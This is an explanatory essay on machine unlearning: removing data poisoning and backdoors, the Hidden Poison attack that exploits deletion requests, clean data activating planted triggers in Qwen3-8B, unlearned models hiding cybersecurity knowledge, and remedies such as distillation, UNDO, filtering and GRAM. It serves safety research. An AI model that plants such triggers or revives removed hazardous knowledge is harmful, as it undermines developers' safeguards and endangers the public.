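A developer will rarely have a full list of the poisoned examples. Inspecting a random sample of a web-scale dataset finds only some of them, and the model still learns the same rule from those left in the retain set. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this by adding a small white patch to 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and changing their labels to a single class. They then removed part of the poison and retrained from scratch. The backdoor did not weaken until they had removed at least 80% of the poisoned images, because the model could still learn it from the remaining hundred or so.

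Retraining is therefore the wrong target in this situation. A method that imitates the retrained model perfectly, with a KLoM of zero, would also reproduce the backdoor. This applies to DMM and any other method with the same goal. A better attribution method would help only if the developer also used it to find the missing examples.

Selective Synaptic Dampening, one of the methods that Goel and colleagues tested, did much better than retraining. It looks for weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the other data, and shrinks them. It removed the backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned data, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine percentage points. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, later reduced the average accuracy loss in their own tests from 5.68 to 1.41 points. The technique seems to work because a backdoor depends on a few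 unusual weights. When Goel and colleagues instead swapped the labels of many cats and dogs, the damage was spread over more of the network and dampening did nothing. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as degrading rapidly when the developer has found less than 80% of the manipulated data.

An attacker can exploit even correct unlearning. *Hidden Poison* describes an attack in which the attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data, along with others that cancel their effect, so the model behaves normally. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the cancelling examples. Retraining without them lets the poisoned examples take effect, and so would any unlearning method that faithfully imitates retraining.

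### Effects that depend on the rest of the data

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can also activate a poison. In their simplest experiment, they put a white patch on 500 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The trained classifier labelled only 9.8% of patched test images of those four digits as "7". Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised the figure to 60.5%.

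They explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned images, the patch always appears with a digit from 0 to 4, so the classifier can learn to predict the label from the digit's shape. The clean images show the same shapes with the correct labels, so only the patch can explain the 7s.

The effect was larger in a language model. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the model wrote under instructions to answer in German. Every request for a list contained the name Michael, and no list contained a German word. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 lists from a copy without the instruction, the model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. With data that taught the model to cheat on tasks, adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% on prompts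 that resembled the training prompt.

This is a problem for any method that adds up the separate effects of training examples, although Clarke and colleagues did not test one. The poisoned lists alone produced no German, and neither did clean lists alone. A linear function that gives zero for each group must also give zero for both together, but the observed rate was 72%. Datamodels might still predict what happens when a developer deletes only the poison, since they learn their weights from random subsets that keep plenty of clean data. But in those subsets, more clean lists would also mean more German, so the datamodel would probably attribute some of the German to the clean lists. A developer who deleted the examples with the highest weights could therefore remove clean data and keep some of the poison. The backdoor might then fade, but return when someone next trained the model on ordinary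 examples of the same kind.

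## Why matching a retrained model may not remove hazardous knowledge

A backdoor comes from examples that someone planted, so a model retrained without any of them won't have the backdoor. Retraining is less certain to remove hazardous knowledge, because the model may learn it from other training data. An unlearned model may also give the same answers as the retrained one but retain something in its weights that the retrained one never learned.

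### Knowledge that survives retraining

The Harry Potter example that Georgiev and colleagues use also shows a limit of their goal, since even a perfect unlearner might still complete the line about telephone calls. That does little harm to a copyright holder, but retaining a dangerous laboratory procedure would be more serious. If a textbook describes the procedure, a model retrained without the most alarming paper can still explain it, and so should a faithful imitation of that model.

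*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case from copyright. The developers of CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training set had no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, so CommonCanvas is in effect a model retrained without them. Yet the prompt "Mickey Mouse" produces a recognisable Mickey, because the training set included people's own photographs of the character, such as ones taken at Disney World.

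Even if the forget set should have included the photographs, it is hard to know what else to include, as with Liu's Biden example. For Spiderman, Bogen and colleagues ask whether a developer should also remove pictures of people in Halloween costumes, or everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. A narrow forget set leaves the character in the model, while a broad one removes much that nobody objected to. Neither retraining, often called the "gold standard" of unlearning, nor DMM can settle this question, because someone has to choose the forget set first. Seth Neel, who co-wrote the DMM paper with Georgiev, also co-wrote this critique.

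Some knowledge may not be in any single document. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough information to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, though nobody would want a model that knew no school chemistry. They also imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of many similar people. Given the person's address and a few other details, the model may still infer their health. Users can also supply the removed information in a prompt, and the model may then reason about it as if it had never unlearned anything. Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP don't check for this.

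Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to dangerous capabilities in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They distinguish knowledge, such as a specific fact, from a capability, which emerges when a model combines many facts and skills. A model that has unlearned certain cyberattacks might rebuild them from basic programming concepts. They consider the effect of particular training examples relatively easy to remove, general knowledge spread over many examples harder, and an ability that comes from combining several basic skills hardest, because it has no identifiable source in the data.

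This last case is especially difficult for DMM. If the ability to write an exploit comes from thousands of ordinary programming lessons, each lesson will have only a tiny datamodel weight. Even a perfect attribution method could not identify a small forget set that accounts for the ability, because none would exist.

Barez and colleagues add that removing knowledge can make a model less safe. For example, a model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to notice and avoid them in new situations. They consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning and recommend that researchers develop other ways to control capabilities. Their argument is largely conceptual, and they do not estimate how often models rebuild a dangerous ability from harmless material. How often this happens probably depends on the subject. A capable model may work out a textbook reaction from general principles,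 but it is less likely to guess an experimental detail that only a few specialists have published.

None of this contradicts the DMM paper, because Georgiev and colleagues claim only to remove the influence of chosen training examples, whatever the model can still do afterwards. The objection is to using such a method to remove hazardous knowledge, although the paper's introduction suggests this kind of use by mentioning the alignment of language models.

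The objection also applies to every other method that chooses what a model learns from, including filtering the data before training. But filtering can still make a model safer, as the experiments described below show. So at least some hazardous knowledge must depend on documents that a developer can find, and a retrained model is a reasonable target for removing that knowledge.

Bogen and colleagues suggest that many people who ask for unlearning really want to suppress certain outputs. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do this with a filter that checks each answer. But anyone who downloads an open model's weights can run it without a filter, so what the weights contain matters much more for open models.

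### Equal outputs, different weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tested whether matching a retrained model's outputs removes the underlying ability, using two small models based on Google's Gemma 2 design. It cites the DMM paper for its idea of an oracle.

The first model had 100 million parameters and learned from two billion tokens, half of them English and half Korean. The goal was to remove its ability in Korean, so the oracle was a model of the same design trained only on the English half. The second model had 300 million parameters and learned all four operations of arithmetic, along with some English text. Its oracle learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division.

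The researchers then fine-tuned each original model to reproduce its oracle's outputs. They used both kinds of data, so the Korean-speaking model also learned to respond to Korean text like a model that had never seen Korean. By the end, the difference between each model's outputs and its oracle's was close to zero. For comparison, they trained a new model with random starting weights on the same oracle outputs until it matched them about equally well.

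Finally, the researchers tested relearning by fine-tuning all three models on the removed material for 500 steps and measuring how fast the ability came back. For the language models, this was about eight million tokens of Korean. They repeated the test with ten step sizes, since a single badly chosen one might make a model look more resistant than it was. At every step size, the original model that had been matched to the oracle relearned much faster than the oracle. The new model relearned at about the same speed as the oracle.

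Fine-tuning on Korean would teach any model some Korean, so relearning alone proves little. The experiment is convincing because it compares three models that gave nearly the same outputs and received the same fine-tuning, and only the one that had once known Korean learned it quickly. The new model's slower learning also shows that the skill was not hidden in the oracle's outputs. Something useful for Korean must have remained in the original model's weights.

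This is a failure to unlearn under the formal definition, which covers every property of a model, including "reaches a certain level of Korean within 100 steps of fine-tuning". If matched models usually have this property and retrained ones almost never do, the inequalities can't hold for small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. But KLoM and U-LiRA, the tests used in place of the definition, can't detect a difference that appears only after more training, because they use only the model's current outputs.

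DMM may well have the same weakness. Georgiev and colleagues found that oracle matching produces a model "close in parameter space" to the original. They present this as an advantage because it means a little fine-tuning is enough. But a small change to the weights may also leave most of what the network learned in place and change only how the network uses it. This is an inference from the two papers, neither of which shows it for DMM.

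This comparison may be misleading for two reasons. The experiment used true oracle outputs, while DMM uses predictions of them, although it is hard to see why less accurate targets would remove more knowledge. The experiment also tried to remove a much larger share of the training data. Korean made up half of the language model's data, whereas the largest group of related images that Georgiev and colleagues removed from CIFAR-10 was 1% of the training set. A classifier that has seen a few hundred extra pictures of dogs has less knowledge that could remain hidden than a model that has learned a language. Hazardous knowledge probably falls somewhere between these cases.

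How much this matters depends on who can train the model. If a company keeps the weights private and does no further training, users see only the model's outputs. The risk is greater for open models and for services that let customers fine-tune. Barez and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuning on even a small amount of harmless, unrelated data can bring back unlearned knowledge, so a customer might restore it unintentionally.

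### Hidden knowledge in models that had unlearned hacking

Larger language models show a similar gap between the answers they give and the knowledge they contain, though this evidence comes from unlearning methods other than oracle matching. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning for WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of the WMDP benchmark. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

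The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes a test of 23 models after unlearning, using a benchmark of 1,987 four-option questions. When the models had to pick a letter, some scored close to 25%, no better than guessing. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Fourteen of the models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

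Shone and Dunlap found that the methods whose effect generalised seemed to work through something like a backdoor, so the models were not necessarily pretending. According to 凤凰网, text about cybersecurity acts as the trigger and disrupts the model's internal calculations. Barez and colleagues had already described a similar finding about representation misdirection, the method that Li and colleagues released with WMDP. Much of its effect seemed to come from noise that the model adds to its own calculations when it detects a harmful subject. A developer who uses such a method may in effect be planting a backdoor that is meant to protect.

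The 23 models provide little direct evidence about DMM, because the unlearning used on them aims for low scores rather than a match with a retrained model. They do show that a low WMDP score is weak evidence of removal. The other nine models may also have kept the knowledge, since a model might fail this test too and still relearn quickly.

### Starting from damaged or fresh weights

In the Korean experiment, imitating the oracle did work when the imitator started from random weights. The oracle's behaviour was therefore a good enough target, and the problem was fine-tuning a network that already had the skill. This suggests passing the desired behaviour on to a new network through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs, and then discarding the old network.

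*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports that this also works without an oracle. The researchers applied one of three ordinary unlearning methods to a model, then trained a randomly initialised model on the unlearned model's outputs. The new model relearned the removed ability much more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The protection depended on how well the first step worked. On arithmetic, representation misdirection left the model with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, against 80% for a method that makes the model maximally uncertain about the unwanted material. Distilling the model unlearned with representation misdirection also gave weaker protection.

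To avoid the full cost of training a new model, the researchers developed a compromise called UNDO, short for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs". It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. If $\theta$ stands for the weights after ordinary unlearning and $N$ for random noise of the kind used to start a new network, the damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N.$$

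The number $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. Setting $\alpha = 0$ changes nothing, while $\alpha = \beta = 1$ restarts the model from random weights. At settings between these, the damaged model learns from the undamaged one until it has regained at least 95% of its performance on the abilities it should keep, or has gone through the training data once.

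More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took more computation to repair. For Korean, even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, while multiplication and division needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute that retraining took. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, while filtering requires classifying all of it.

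The results were less clear on hazardous knowledge. The researchers applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and tested it on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. The treated model resisted relearning better than models given ordinary unlearning, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average. Some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data. A company with more computing power could check this.

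Oracle matching took a small fraction of the compute of retraining, whereas UNDO's full protection takes more than half. A developer could combine the two approaches by using DMM for the first step and then distilling the result into damaged or fresh weights. A better first step seems to give a better final model, so DMM's accuracy would still be useful even if its low compute use were not. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would first require datamodels that work for language models. Distillation would add little compute for developers who already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one, as many do to reduce running costs.

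### Keeping the knowledge out or apart

Developers can also filter out hazardous material before training. According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI filtered the training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology knowledge, and reused filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. The card has no information about who built the filters.

DMM tries to imitate a model retrained without the forget set. If the forget set is the documents that a filter removes, that is a model trained on filtered data. Experiments on filtering therefore show roughly how well DMM could work if it imitated the retrained model perfectly. When researchers filtered text on dual-use biology (biology with both helpful and harmful uses) out of the training data, the models did as well as before on four general benchmarks. They also resisted attempts to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million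 tokens. This is good evidence that the retrained model is a useful target in at least one dangerous field, but a user may still supply the missing facts in a prompt.

Filtering produces a model with one fixed set of abilities, so a vaccine laboratory that needs advanced virology would need a separate model, at the full cost of training. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way to avoid this called GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), which the company developed with the research firm AE Studio. GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer of the network and divides them into modules, one for each dangerous subject. On ordinary text, the network trains as usual. On virology text, the rest of the network still helps predict the next word, but training changes only the virology module. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in that module, which the developer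 can delete for the public and keep for approved users. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible combinations of modules.

In a test with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language, deleting a module removed the ability about as well as filtering, with no loss of general performance. The resulting model also resisted relearning about as well as a filtered one. An unlearning method applied after training only suppressed the knowledge, and a small amount of fine-tuning brought it back. GRAM did about as well as filtering at all seven model sizes the researchers tried, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the difference between having a module and lacking it grew with model size.

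The largest of these models is small by current standards, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a real task. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Like filtering, GRAM requires developers to choose the dangerous subjects before training, so it can't help with existing models or unforeseen dangers. Anthropic also concedes that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly, which is an argument Barez and colleagues make against unlearning.
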